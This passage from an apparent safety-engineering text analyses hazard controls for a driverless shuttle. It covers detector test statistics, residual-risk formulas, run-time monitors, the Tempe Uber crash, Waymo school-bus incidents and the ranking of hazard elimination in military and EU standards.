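Even a perfect test score would not prove that the error was gone. If the detector misses a proportion *p* of partly hidden pedestrians, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent test images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 3/*n*, so a larger test can rule out smaller miss rates but can never show that the rate is zero. A clean result on 1,000 images is compatible with a miss rate of 0.3 per cent, and at that rate a shuttle that passes 200 partly hidden pedestrians a day would miss about four a week. To support a rate below one in a million, the makers would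 need about three million images without a miss, all representative of the streets on the route.

Engineers can calculate the limits of low-sun conditions and test right up to them, but nobody can list every way a person might be partly hidden.

Waymo's school bus update offers some evidence from the road, although it concerns a whole driving system and the recall report does not mention retraining. Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January. Five occurred between Waymo's letter of 5 November announcing the fix and 20 November. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that cannot explain the later violations. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses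 for a four-hour test with two cars, and two or three more violations followed.

One of the January cases had a different immediate cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car's software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The old conflict over priority may have been gone by then, but a person's mistake could still cause the car to pass a school bus.

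The regulator has not determined whether the update worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents came after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true. A long period without citations is good evidence that violations have become rarer, but it does not show that a particular cause can no longer occur.

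The shuttle's makers should record C3 in the same way, "Misses of partly hidden pedestrians are still possible. They fell from one in ten to one in twenty on the test images and are more frequent behind bus shelters and other pedestrians." When a team finds no feasible control, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a fundamental redesign or limits on use. Running the shuttle on a closed track would be such a redesign. On an open street, C3 stays on the list, and the shuttle needs another control that works when the detector has missed someone.

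## Detecting and managing a cause that remains

Partly hidden pedestrians (C3) will stay on the shuttle's list of causes, and so will low sun (C1) if the makers keep the current cameras. A control that leaves its cause in place has to work every time the cause occurs. For it to work, the system has to detect the cause in time, respond, and then reach a safe state.

| Link | With low sun (C1) | How the link can break |
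|---|---|---|
| The cause occurs | The sun blinds the cameras as the shuttle turns west | The glare comes from a direction the designers did not plan for, such as off a wet road |
| The system detects it | Software finds that the images have washed out | The glare distorts the distance estimate, but the images still pass the software's check |
| It does so in time | The software reports the fault before the shuttle drifts towards the footpath | The software waits for several bad images before it reports anything |
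| It responds | The software orders the shuttle to slow down and stop | The brakes are worn (C5), or another program overrides the order |
| It reaches a safe state | The shuttle stands clear of people and traffic | The shuttle stops on a crossing, or the car behind runs into it |

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues found several of these breaks when they ran a self-driving golf cart on rollers in a small test room (*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, 2020). The camera software often classified a panel printed with a car as a bed. It also misjudged distances, so the cart sometimes braked for an object that was a safe distance away. After a single brake command, the cart could not speed up again until it had stopped completely. The designers relied on a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to cover the camera's blind spot, but the lidar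 missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance. When the testers moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it, the cart still stopped much later than it should have according to its data log.

The cramped room may explain some of the distance errors, but the poor detection, the forced stop and the blind-spot failure had not appeared in an entirely virtual simulation. To reduce needless stops, the team proposed that the cart brake only after several brake signals in a row. This would also delay necessary braking. At 20 images a second, waiting for five images takes a quarter of a second, in which a shuttle at 30 km/h travels two metres.

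### How much risk remains

For a control that detects and manages, the *p* in *ReSonAte*'s barrier formula, *r*(1 − *p*), is the product of two probabilities: *c*, the chance that the system detects the cause in time, and *m*, the chance that the response is then safe. The control also adds a risk of its own, because it sometimes responds when nothing is wrong. If false alarms occur at a rate *f* and each does harm with probability *h*, then:

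residual rate = *r*(1 − *cm*) + *fh*

Suppose that low sun blinds the shuttle's cameras 0.001 times per hour, averaged over the year. The software detects this in time in 99 per cent of cases (*c* = 0.99), and the response is safe in 95 per cent of those (*m* = 0.95). False alarms occur 0.01 times per hour, and one in a thousand does harm (*h* = 0.001). Then:

*r*(1 − *cm*) = 0.001 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) = 5.95 per 100,000 hours

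*fh* = 0.01 × 0.001 = 1.0 per 100,000 hours

The total is 6.95 per 100,000 hours, compared with 100 if the shuttle had no control against low sun. The next table breaks the total down by which link failed and shows the effect of three changes.

| Change | Missed or late | Unsafe response | Harmful false alarm | Total per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.95 | 1.00 | 6.95 |
| Raise *c* to 0.999 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
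| Raise *c* to 0.999, but false alarms double | 0.10 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 7.10 |
| Raise *m* to 0.99 instead | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.99 |

Cutting missed and late detections to a tenth lowers the total by only 12 per cent, because most of the total comes from failures in the response. Even perfect detection would leave a rate of 6.0. If the engineers improve detection this much by making the software more sensitive, and false alarms double as a result, the shuttle becomes slightly more dangerous than before. By contrast, raising *m* to 0.99 more than halves the total.

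The formula counts every unmanaged blinding as harmful, although the footpath may be empty. This is cautious, but it can mislead engineers about what to fix. If someone is standing at the kerb in only one unmanaged blinding in ten, blinding by the sun causes harm about 0.6 times per 100,000 hours and false alarms cause harm 1.0 times. Engineers would then do better to reduce false alarms.

An average rate can also be far below the rate in particular conditions. Ten blindings in 10,000 hours is a rate of 0.001 per hour, but if all ten fall within 200 hours of winter afternoons, the rate in those hours is 0.05 per hour. The response may be less safe then too, because a driver following the shuttle into the sun is also dazzled and may not see it brake. The makers should therefore measure *m* in low sun.

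### Sensors that fail together

To detect camera errors, the shuttle needs something to check the cameras against. In their 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues describe software that maintains a model of the surroundings, uses it to predict each sensor's next reading, and compares that prediction with the actual reading. If only one sensor differs from its prediction, that sensor is probably faulty. If all the forward-facing cameras differ but no other sensors do, the cause may be outside the vehicle, such as dazzling sun. If many different sensors differ, something in the street has probably changed, and the software has to update its model.

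Extra sensors can also outvote a faulty one. In an example from the templates, five independent sensors each find 90 per cent of the objects present, and a majority vote among them finds 99.1 per cent.

This result assumes that the sensors miss objects independently. Suppose each sensor still misses one object in ten, but half of its misses are objects that all five sensors miss. The majority vote then misses about 5.1 per cent of objects, six times as many as before. Bloomfield and colleagues expect rain to be a fairly mild shared problem, because it disturbs each sensor differently and the disagreement can be seen. An object absent from the training data is worse, since the sensors may all fail to identify it and agree on the wrong answer.

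Experiments with conventional software show that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The 2020 study by Bloomfield and colleagues cites a NASA-funded experiment on missile-detection programs and a programming competition with thousands of entrants. On average, adding a second program made failures ten to a hundred times rarer. If each program failed once in 10,000 uses and the failures were independent, both would fail together only once in 100 million uses, making failures 10,000 times rarer. One explanation is that some cases are hard for everyone, so programmers working separately make similar mistakes.

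Retraining can create a shared failure where there was none. In the same study, retraining a neural network that recognises attacks on computer networks raised its accuracy from 97.7 to 99 per cent. But of the 170,603 test cases, the retrained model got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. If the shuttle's detector changed in this way, it might start to miss some of the pedestrians that the lidar also misses, even if its overall accuracy improved. The team did not test this with a camera and a lidar, and could not rule it out. After each retraining, the makers should therefore check the sensors together as well as the detector alone.

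A majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between two sensors. The golf cart's designers gave more weight to the lidar's distance and used the camera's as a check. The shuttle could act on the shorter distance, which protects pedestrians but causes more false alarms.

### Run-time monitors

Designers can also add a run-time monitor, a simpler part that checks a complex one and intervenes when something looks wrong. One monitor can manage several causes. The monitor in the 2021 templates consists of three kinds of check, called "guards", and recovery functions.

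An environment guard checks whether the component can handle its current surroundings. For C1, it could calculate the sun's position from the clock and the direction of the street. The calculation does not depend on the cameras, but the guard would also slow the shuttle on cloudy afternoons, when the sun cannot blind them.

A health guard examines the component itself. One method makes small changes to the parts of an image that matter most to the detector, then counts how often the detector still gives the same answer. An answer that keeps changing is unreliable. The method is poor at recognising unfamiliar scenes, because the detector may give the same wrong answer to every version of the image. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend using it only together with other guards.

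A behaviour guard checks whether outputs stay within set limits, such as a maximum speed in bad weather, so it cannot catch an error that stays within them. When the shuttle's detector misses a partly hidden pedestrian, it reports an empty footpath, which is a normal output. To catch C3, the guard needs information from another source, such as a lidar reading of a solid object where the detector reports nothing.

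Developers need more confidence in a guard than in the component it checks. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore use no machine learning in the guards and recovery functions in their example, so that engineers can verify them by conventional methods.

A guard is of little use if it fails at the same time as the component it guards. Suppose a guard checks the brightness of the same images that the detector uses. If the camera freezes, both keep receiving a clear but outdated picture of the street, and the guard detects no fault. A shared computer or positioning signal can also make both fail together. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the guard a different type of input and its own computer. If some dependence remains, the estimates in the safety case should account for it.

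In the formula, *c* is therefore the chance that the guard detects the problem in time when the sun has blinded the cameras. A guard that works 99 per cent of the time on ordinary days might detect only half of these blindings, because the glare affects it too. With *c* at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the residual rate rises from 6.95 to 53.5 per 100,000 hours.

### Slowing down after a fault

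Once a guard detects a problem, the recovery function can correct the vehicle's course, reduce its speed or capability, stop it temporarily, or abandon the trip. Hawkins and colleagues develop the second option as a "reduced operating domain", a set of extra limits that apply only in a particular condition, often after a fault. Their shuttle enters one when it loses its long-range sensors (C2). The makers can also keep the operating domain unchanged and reduce what the system does. At emergency roadworks, for example, a car might keep steering within its lane and hand everything else to the driver, which a driverless shuttle cannot do.

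The reduced speed has to let the shuttle stop within the distance its remaining sensors cover. If the shuttle travels at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react and brakes with deceleration *a*, and its short-range sensors reach a distance *d*, then:

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*

With a range of 8 metres, a reaction time of half a second and braking at 3 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 20 km/h. If worn brakes (C5) reduce the deceleration to 2 m/s², the shuttle needs 10.5 metres to stop from that speed. A speed limit that manages C2 with good brakes is too high when C5 is also present, so the makers should calculate it for the worst brakes that maintenance allows.

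The shuttle is also at risk while it slows down. If it is travelling at 30 km/h when the long-range sensor fails, and starts to brake half a second later, it covers nearly 11 metres before it slows to 20 km/h. Until then, it is going too fast to stop within the distance its short-range sensors cover. The designers can shorten the distance it covers at these speeds with faster fault detection or harder braking, but harder braking may throw standing passengers to the floor.

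Low sun is also difficult because it can flicker between houses. A shuttle that slowed down for every flash and sped up in every shadow would confuse the drivers behind it. Hawkins and colleagues describe this "flip-flopping" at the edge of an operating domain, and suggest treating the system as outside its domain for a minimum time after each crossing. For each street, that time has to be long enough to stop the flip-flopping but short enough that the shuttle doesn't crawl along a shaded road for no reason.

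The last step is to reach a safe state. Stopping is often the simplest choice, but it isn't safe everywhere. Hawkins and colleagues mention a drone that a storm has blown out to sea, where landing may be the wrong response. The shuttle should not stop on a railway crossing or across the entrance to a fire station. Its makers therefore need to list the places where it can stop safely and check that it can reach one from every point on the route using only the sensors that still work.

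### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, was driving itself with one employee in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how much Uber relied on that employee.

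The operator's job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Uber's software did not consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. Uber knew that people did this, because its operator training included jaywalkers, and it relied mainly on the operator to manage this cause.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
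|---|---|
| About 6 | The employee looks down to where she has put her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discards the record of her movement |
| 1.2 | The software finds that she is in the car's path and that its permitted braking cannot prevent a collision; it suppresses braking for one second |
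| About 1 | The employee looks up |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, and the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The employee starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. In the formula, this lowered *f* but gave up time, and Uber relied on the employee to compensate. But the software didn't alert her when the suppression began, and the car covered nearly 19 metres in that second. The software was also designed not to brake hard when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

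Other controls were missing. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked, but a British test on a closed course also found that a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

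About five months earlier, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. A camera faced the remaining employee, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Each of these decisions made safety depend more on the same person. If she was not watching the road, there was no alert to warn her, the braking was disabled, and nobody else was in the car to notice a hazard.

The NTSB named the employee's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television programme and had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also named contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

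Firing one inattentive employee would not have solved the problem. The NTSB cites research finding that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and worse when it seldom fails. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. A supervisor's *c* can therefore fall as the software improves, so engineers should not assume it is constant.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, each car again carried two people, and a camera system alerted the one in the driver's seat if they looked away for several seconds. Uber had also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It had ended the suppression and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

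### When there is no driver

Without an employee on board, the shuttle loses this control, along with help that may not have been recorded as a control. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in an excerpt titled *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, explain how this happens with ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Under the standard, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and how well a driver could control it. If a competent driver could cope with a fault, the part that causes it can meet less demanding requirements.

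A car's makers may expect the driver to press harder on the pedal when the brakes lose power assistance, or to hold the car straight after a tyre bursts. Koopman, Kane and Black also mention a driver who stops a car by starlight after its headlights fail. When the makers convert such a car to drive itself, its parts still meet only the requirements that assumed a driver.

The shuttle's makers have to replace the driver's role in detecting and managing faults such as worn brakes (C5). A bus driver who notices that the brakes feel weak starts braking earlier and reports the fault at the depot. The shuttle would need software that compares commanded and actual deceleration, slows the shuttle when they differ, and calls for maintenance. If the makers bought the basic vehicle from another company, they should ask which faults its engineers expected a driver to handle. If they cannot get an answer,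 Koopman, Kane and Black recommend analysing the vehicle's own components for faults that the driving system must manage, and treating defects reported in similar production vehicles as credible faults in this one.

A remote supervisor can do only part of a driver's job. Hawkins and colleagues report that a person taking over an autonomous car can need around 35 seconds to steer it steadily. A shuttle at 20 km/h travels nearly 200 metres in that time. Remote staff also find it harder to understand the situation from a distance, and they lose skill if they seldom have to act. They are therefore too slow to control C1 or C3 while the shuttle is moving.

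Remote staff can be useful once the shuttle has stopped itself. They can look at the camera images, speak to the passengers and decide whether to send a mechanic. Even then, they can make mistakes. In Austin, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that the bus ahead was not a school bus with active signals. Hawkins and colleagues warn that an operator who misunderstands a situation may override a system that is behaving safely, and that confusion over who is in charge can itself cause unsafe actions. The shuttle's makers could let remote staff order a stop at any time, but have the shuttle check the way ahead with its own sensors before it obeys an order to move.

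## Why removal is ranked first, and when it should not be

With a guard against low sun (C1), the shuttle has a residual rate of 6.95 per 100,000 hours, and the rate stays that low only while the software and brakes work and the maintenance staff do their jobs. Under standards for military equipment and for machinery, designers should try removal first and use other measures for whatever remains. This order is a sensible starting point, but a team that follows it without comparing the risks can make a vehicle more dangerous.

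### The military order of precedence

The Department of Defense ranks five kinds of measure "in order of decreasing effectiveness". Designers move down the list when a measure is not feasible or does not reduce the risk enough.

| Step | Measure | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design or material | Run on a track that pedestrians cannot enter |
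| 2 | Alter the design to make an accident less severe or less likely | Fit a soft front |
| 3 | Add engineered features or devices | Install software that detects glare and stops the shuttle |
| 4 | Provide warning devices | Sound a bell when the camera images wash out |
| 5 | Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Put up signs at the kerb |

The list ranks ways of dealing with hazards, so a team that applies it to causes has to distinguish carefully between the first two steps. Cameras that the sun cannot blind remove C1 but not the hazard, so in military terms they are a design alteration (step 2).

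Steps 4 and 5 depend on people noticing a warning or following a rule. The shuttle has no crew to do either, and pedestrians may not know what the bell means. The makers of an uncrewed vehicle therefore have to find most of their controls in the first three steps.

The ranking is decades old. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) has four steps, with elimination and other design changes together in the first. Safety devices come second, warning devices third, and procedures and training last. The 1993 version keeps these steps but says that designers who cannot eliminate a hazard should reduce its risk to a level that the managing authority accepts.

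Some of the wording has loosened over time. The 1977 edition let designers turn to procedures and training only where better measures were "impossible" or inadequate. By 1993 "impossible" had become "impractical", and in 2012 it became "not feasible". The 1993 edition prohibits written warnings as the only protection against the two most severe classes of hazard, unless the managing authority grants a waiver. The 2012 edition says only that designers should avoid relying solely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment for such hazards. However, the 2012 edition is stricter than the 1993 edition about elimination. The 1977 probability scale had a level for physically impossible accidents, the 1993 scale stopped at "Improbable", and the 2012 edition restored the level as "Eliminated".

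A successor, MIL-STD-882F, is still only a possibility. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, DeLuca and Vega (2024) report that a technical group found 62 gaps in the current edition. The Pentagon could revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government, and the Air Force would write 882F only if a revision was approved. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still used 882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May.

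### Inherent safety and European law

Chemical engineers call a similar idea inherent safety. Trevor Kletz, a British safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, developed it after an explosion at a plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. He summed it up in the title of a lecture, "What you don't have, can't leak". Kletz urged designers to keep less of a dangerous substance on site, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions and simplify the plant before adding alarms and shut-off valves.

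On a road, the nearest equivalent to keeping a smaller stock of chemicals is reducing kinetic energy. A shuttle at 15 km/h has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h. New cameras help only against the sun, while halving the speed makes a collision less severe whatever its cause, including causes nobody has listed. However, it removes none of the five causes.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes a similar ranking legally binding, and manufacturers must follow its steps "in the order given". They must first eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks through "inherently safe" design. They must then protect people against the remaining risks, and finally tell users about any risk left over and any training or protective equipment they need. The US ranking allows for cost, schedule and performance, while the European one makes an exception only for what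 is not possible. However, a general clause in the regulation also takes the state of the art into account.

The same annex applies the ranking to small details. If fitting a part wrongly could be dangerous, the manufacturer must design it so that nobody can fit it wrongly, and may rely on a label only where this fails. An emergency stop may only supplement other safeguards, not replace them.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive without a transition period, as Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) explains. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the European Commission must add detailed requirements for machinery that uses AI to the regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation covers machines such as factory robots, while road vehicles like the shuttle have their own approval rules.

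### The case for removal

The military list does not explain why effectiveness should fall from one step to the next. Engineers can give several reasons, and each applies better to some removals than to others.

Once the makers have removed a cause, nothing extra has to work at the moment of danger. With the glare guard, detection and response both have to work, and together they succeed only 94 times in 100. The advantage of removal is clearest when the makers delete something, since software that no longer reads a stored kerb line cannot use an outdated one. The advantage is smaller for the new cameras, which need no extra safeguard against glare but must still measure distance correctly. It almost disappears if the makers use a software lock to prevent operation in low sun, because the lock has to work every afternoon.

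Removal also avoids the slow decay of safety devices. The 1977 and 1993 editions of the military standard require periodic checks of such devices, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose the glare guard fails silently once in ten years on average, and staff test it once a year. A failure then lasts half a year on average before anyone finds it, so the guard is out of action about 5 per cent of the time. During that time the rate is 100 per 100,000 hours, and the average becomes:

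0.95 × 6.95 + 0.05 × 100 = 11.6 per 100,000 hours

Monthly tests would lower this to 7.3, but only for as long as the operator pays someone to do them. The new cameras need no guard, so there is nothing to test, but a later change to the system can undo the removal. A mechanic might fit an old-type camera as a spare, or a new software release might start using the stored kerb line again. The makers therefore have to control spare parts and software releases for as long as they claim to have removed the cause.

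False alarms account for 1.0 of the 6.95, and removing a cause produces none. But some removals have a similar drawback. If the shuttle stops running at 15:10 every December afternoon, it also stops on cloudy days when the sun could not have blinded it, and passengers have to find another way home.

A removal can also be easier to argue in a safety case. The makers have to argue that the guard detects glare in time, that the shuttle responds safely and that the guard does not fail together with the cameras. To support a detection rate of 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 300 independent blindings without a miss. At one blinding per 1,000 hours, this would take 300,000 hours of ordinary driving, so they would have to stage most of the tests. They can test the new cameras over a limited range of angles and brightness, but a single blinded camera would refute the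 claim that the sun cannot blind them. A removal is harder to argue than a guard where nobody can list all the conditions to test, as with partly hidden pedestrians (C3).

### A break-even comparison

The makers can compare the two approaches with four quantities. *R* is the residual rate when they manage the cause, and *r* is the rate at which the cause occurs without any control. *q* is the probability that the removal has failed without anyone knowing, and *n* is the rate of any new hazard that the removal creates. On average, removal is safer when:

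*qr* + *n* < *R*

All rates here and in the next table are per 100,000 hours. For C1, *r* is 100 and *R* is 6.95. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the new cameras do not withstand the sun, the expected rate after removal is 0.01 × 100 + *n* = 1.0 + *n*. Removal is therefore the worse choice once *n*, the rate from new hazards, exceeds 5.95. The table shows how quickly this margin shrinks if the chance of failure rises or the alternative improves.

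| Rate when managed | Chance that removal failed | Expected rate after removal, without new hazards | Removal loses if new hazards exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.95 | 1% | 1.0 | 5.95 |
| 6.95 | 5% | 5.0 | 1.95 |
| 6.95 | 7% | 7.0 | Removal has already lost |
| 2.99, with a safer response | 1% | 1.0 | 1.99 |
| 2.99, with a safer response | 3% | 3.0 | Removal has already lost, narrowly |

Suppose the new cameras tolerate direct sun but lose detail at dusk, and this makes the shuttle misjudge its distance from the footpath once in 10,000 hours. That adds 10 per 100,000 hours and brings the total to 11.0, which is worse than keeping the old cameras and the guard. The makers could manage the new cause, for instance by slowing the shuttle at dusk. If this deals with nine in ten of the errors and does no harm of its own, the total falls to 2.0 and the new cameras are again the better choice, although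 the safety case now depends on a control that has to work every evening.

The comparison slightly favours the guard, because it includes doubt about the cameras but none about the guard. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that the guard detects nothing in low sun and still raises false alarms, the guard's expected rate rises to 7.89, and removal is worse only when new hazards exceed 6.89. The calculation also treats all events as equally serious, although a new hazard that bruises a passenger should count for less than one that kills a pedestrian.

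### Doubt and frequency

A 1 per cent chance that a removal has not worked is different from a control that fails in 1 per cent of cases, although both give an average of 1.0 per 100,000 hours. The control will keep mishandling one blinding in 100. The sun either never blinds the new cameras or blinds them as often as it did the old ones, and the makers do not know which. The difference is clearer for a fleet of 100 shuttles that each run 2,000 hours a year.

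| | 1% failure frequency | 1% doubt about removal |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unmanaged blindings a year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 86% | 1% |
| What happens in the bad case | A few scattered events | About 200 blindings a year across the fleet |
| What 5,000 representative hours without an event would show | Very little | The doubt falls from 1% to about 0.007% |

If the removal has failed, it has failed on every shuttle at once, and the makers may already have taken out the guard. A regulator could reasonably worry more about that than about two scattered events a year.

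Evidence can settle a doubt about whether the new cameras work much faster than it can lower an estimated frequency. If they did not work, there would be five blindings on average in 5,000 hours of driving, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent. The fleet drives that many hours in about nine days. But the sun is low enough to blind a camera only in winter, so nine days of driving in July would not test for it. The test could also miss a partial failure. If the only remaining problem were the reflection from one glass building, and it blinded a camera once in 100,000 hours, 5,000 hours of driving would probably not reveal it.

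The makers therefore have a reason to keep the glare software after they fit the new cameras, but only as a recorder. If the software could still slow the shuttle, its false alarms would continue, and the expected total would be 1.06 per 100,000 hours, slightly more than the 1.0 for the cameras alone. As a recorder it would do no harm, and in winter it could show within days if the removal had failed completely.

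The 1 per cent is a judgement, because nobody has a record of thousands of similar camera changes from which to count failures. An engineer who favours removal could write 0.1 per cent instead. It is more useful to work out how high the chance of failure could be before the decision changed. If removal introduces no new hazards, that threshold is 6.95 per cent, so the team only has to agree that the chance is well below one in 14.

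### Objections to putting removal first

Removal can shift risk to places the analysts are not examining. The Department of Defense warns that measures optimised for one discipline may create hazards in others, and a measure that makes a vehicle safer can likewise create hazards on the street. If the shuttle does not run in low sun, its passengers may walk home along the same road, past dazzled drivers. Suppose a fleet runs 10,000 hours a year, 200 of them in low sun, and carries ten people an hour. Managing C1 leaves about 0.7 events a year. Cancelling the 200 hours prevents those events but displaces 2,000 trips, so it makes people safer only if the replacement trips lead to fewer than one comparable event per 2,900 trips, approximately.

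This objection does not refute the ranking, because the displaced risk belongs in *n* and a complete analysis would include it. But a hazard log that covers only the shuttle has no row for someone who would have been a passenger, so the team has to add one deliberately.

Removal can also defeat the system's purpose. Eliminating every hazard the shuttle poses, for example, would mean never letting it leave its depot. Neither the US standard nor the European regulation requires this. The Department of Defense seeks the lowest acceptable risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, and the European Union requires machinery to be fit for its function as well as safe. These qualifications can be abused, because the company that profits from a function usually decides whether it is worth keeping, while pedestrians bear the risk. A team that rejects a removal to preserve a function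 should record who would lose the benefit and how much it matters to them.

Cost can also be a reason not to rank removal first. Replacing the cameras lowers the rate by 5.95 per 100,000 hours, if the new cameras create no new hazard. Making the response to glare safer lowers it by 3.96, which is two-thirds of the benefit. If the safer response costs a tenth as much, the makers could spend the difference on C3 and perhaps prevent more harm overall. They should compare costs over the whole life of the fleet, however, since someone has to keep testing the guard. Removal is also cheaper early in a project. Under the 1993 military standard, projects should include safety features in good time so that they need fewer retrofits. If a team first considers other cameras after it has built 100 shuttles, the change will be expensive partly because of the delay.

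### Do higher-ranked controls work better?

A ranking by type can be wrong about a particular control. A well-tested guard may prevent more harm than a careless attempt at removal. The ranking is most useful before anyone can measure the controls' effects. Both the 1977 and the 1993 military standards state that a project usually cannot quantify a hazard's probability early in design. They recommend setting early priorities by severity alone, because eliminating hazards comes first anyway. Once the makers have test results, they have less reason to rely on a control's type.

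The broadest evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 safety measures, including 16 randomised trials. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when they worked without anyone deciding to use them. Safety training was ineffective without other measures. For the shuttle, this favours a brake test that runs automatically before each trip over a checklist that depot staff have to remember.

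The review supports only part of the ranking. Dyreborg and colleagues grouped elimination and substitution with other engineering controls, so their result does not show that removing a hazard works better than guarding against it. The difference in effectiveness between engineering and training may also be partly due to how specific their targets were. Many of the less effective programmes tried to prevent all workplace injuries at once, while measures based on firm evidence about a cause did better. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and the search ended in July 2015.

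Some health researchers doubt that the ranking suits their field. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) sorted 42 controls that clinical teams in four British hospitals had planned after looking for hazards in their own work. They used a common hierarchy from a US government institute, which ranks elimination and substitution as strongest, engineering controls in the middle, and administrative measures and protective equipment as weakest. One control was a substitution, six were engineering controls and 35 were administrative.

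Liberati and colleagues argue that such labels hide large differences in quality. "Training" can mean a lecture or a realistic simulation for a whole team. The labels also do not show how well a control fits its hazard. If mechanics fit brake pads wrongly because nobody has shown them how, teaching them may help more than adding another sensor. And a control that seems strong in theory may fail if managers do not support it or staff do not adopt it.

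The study's sorting shows how much a control's rank depends on its label. Two researchers sorted the 42 controls separately and disagreed about six. A trolley that keeps equipment for treating sepsis within reach counted as administrative, although it changes the physical ward. Software that holds back a prescription until a pharmacist has checked it counted as engineering, although it still relies on the pharmacist. Liberati and colleagues give good reasons to distrust the labels, but they did not measure whether any of the controls reduced harm, so they did not show that the lower-ranked ones worked.

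Later health research has mostly used the ranking without testing it. In *From safety science to operational reality*, Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026) rated 36 of 39 recommendations from England's national patient safety investigators as weak, three as intermediate and none as strong. Peerally had also helped write the 2017 criticism. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* likewise treats a recommendation's type as a sign of its likely effect. Such counts show which kinds of control organisations choose, but they cannot confirm the ranking because they depend on it.

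In two focus groups held by Peerally and colleagues, the investigators described softening recommendations after the organisations that had to carry them out called them unachievable. This helps explain why weak controls are so common. A shuttle maker's safety team could face the same pressure from colleagues responsible for the budget or the launch date. If the hazard log records only the softened version, a later reviewer cannot tell that anyone considered removal.

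None of these studies compares removal with automatic detection and management, which is the choice the shuttle's makers face with C1. The makers could collect that evidence themselves if both designs were already acceptably safe. Suppose they fit half of their 100 shuttles with the new cameras and leave the other half with the old cameras and the guard. In a year, each half would drive 100,000 hours. In the half with the guard, the makers would expect about 100 blindings, six of them unmanaged, and one harmful false alarm. If the removal works, the half with the new cameras would have no blindings, and any new hazard from those cameras would have a year to appear.

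## Checking that every identified cause has been considered

A team can compare the new cameras with the glare guard only if both are on its list of candidates. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a basic test of completeness for CH1.6, in which the makers show that they reviewed every identified cause for potential controls. For each cause from C1 to C5, the shuttle's makers would record which controls they looked for and what they decided. The check cannot reveal a cause that nobody identified or a control that belongs to no particular cause, such as the soft front.

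### Considered, controlled and sufficiently controlled

When a safety case describes every cause as "addressed", the word could mean that the team considered each cause, that each cause has a control, or that each control is good enough. The check in CH1.6 supports only the first claim.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
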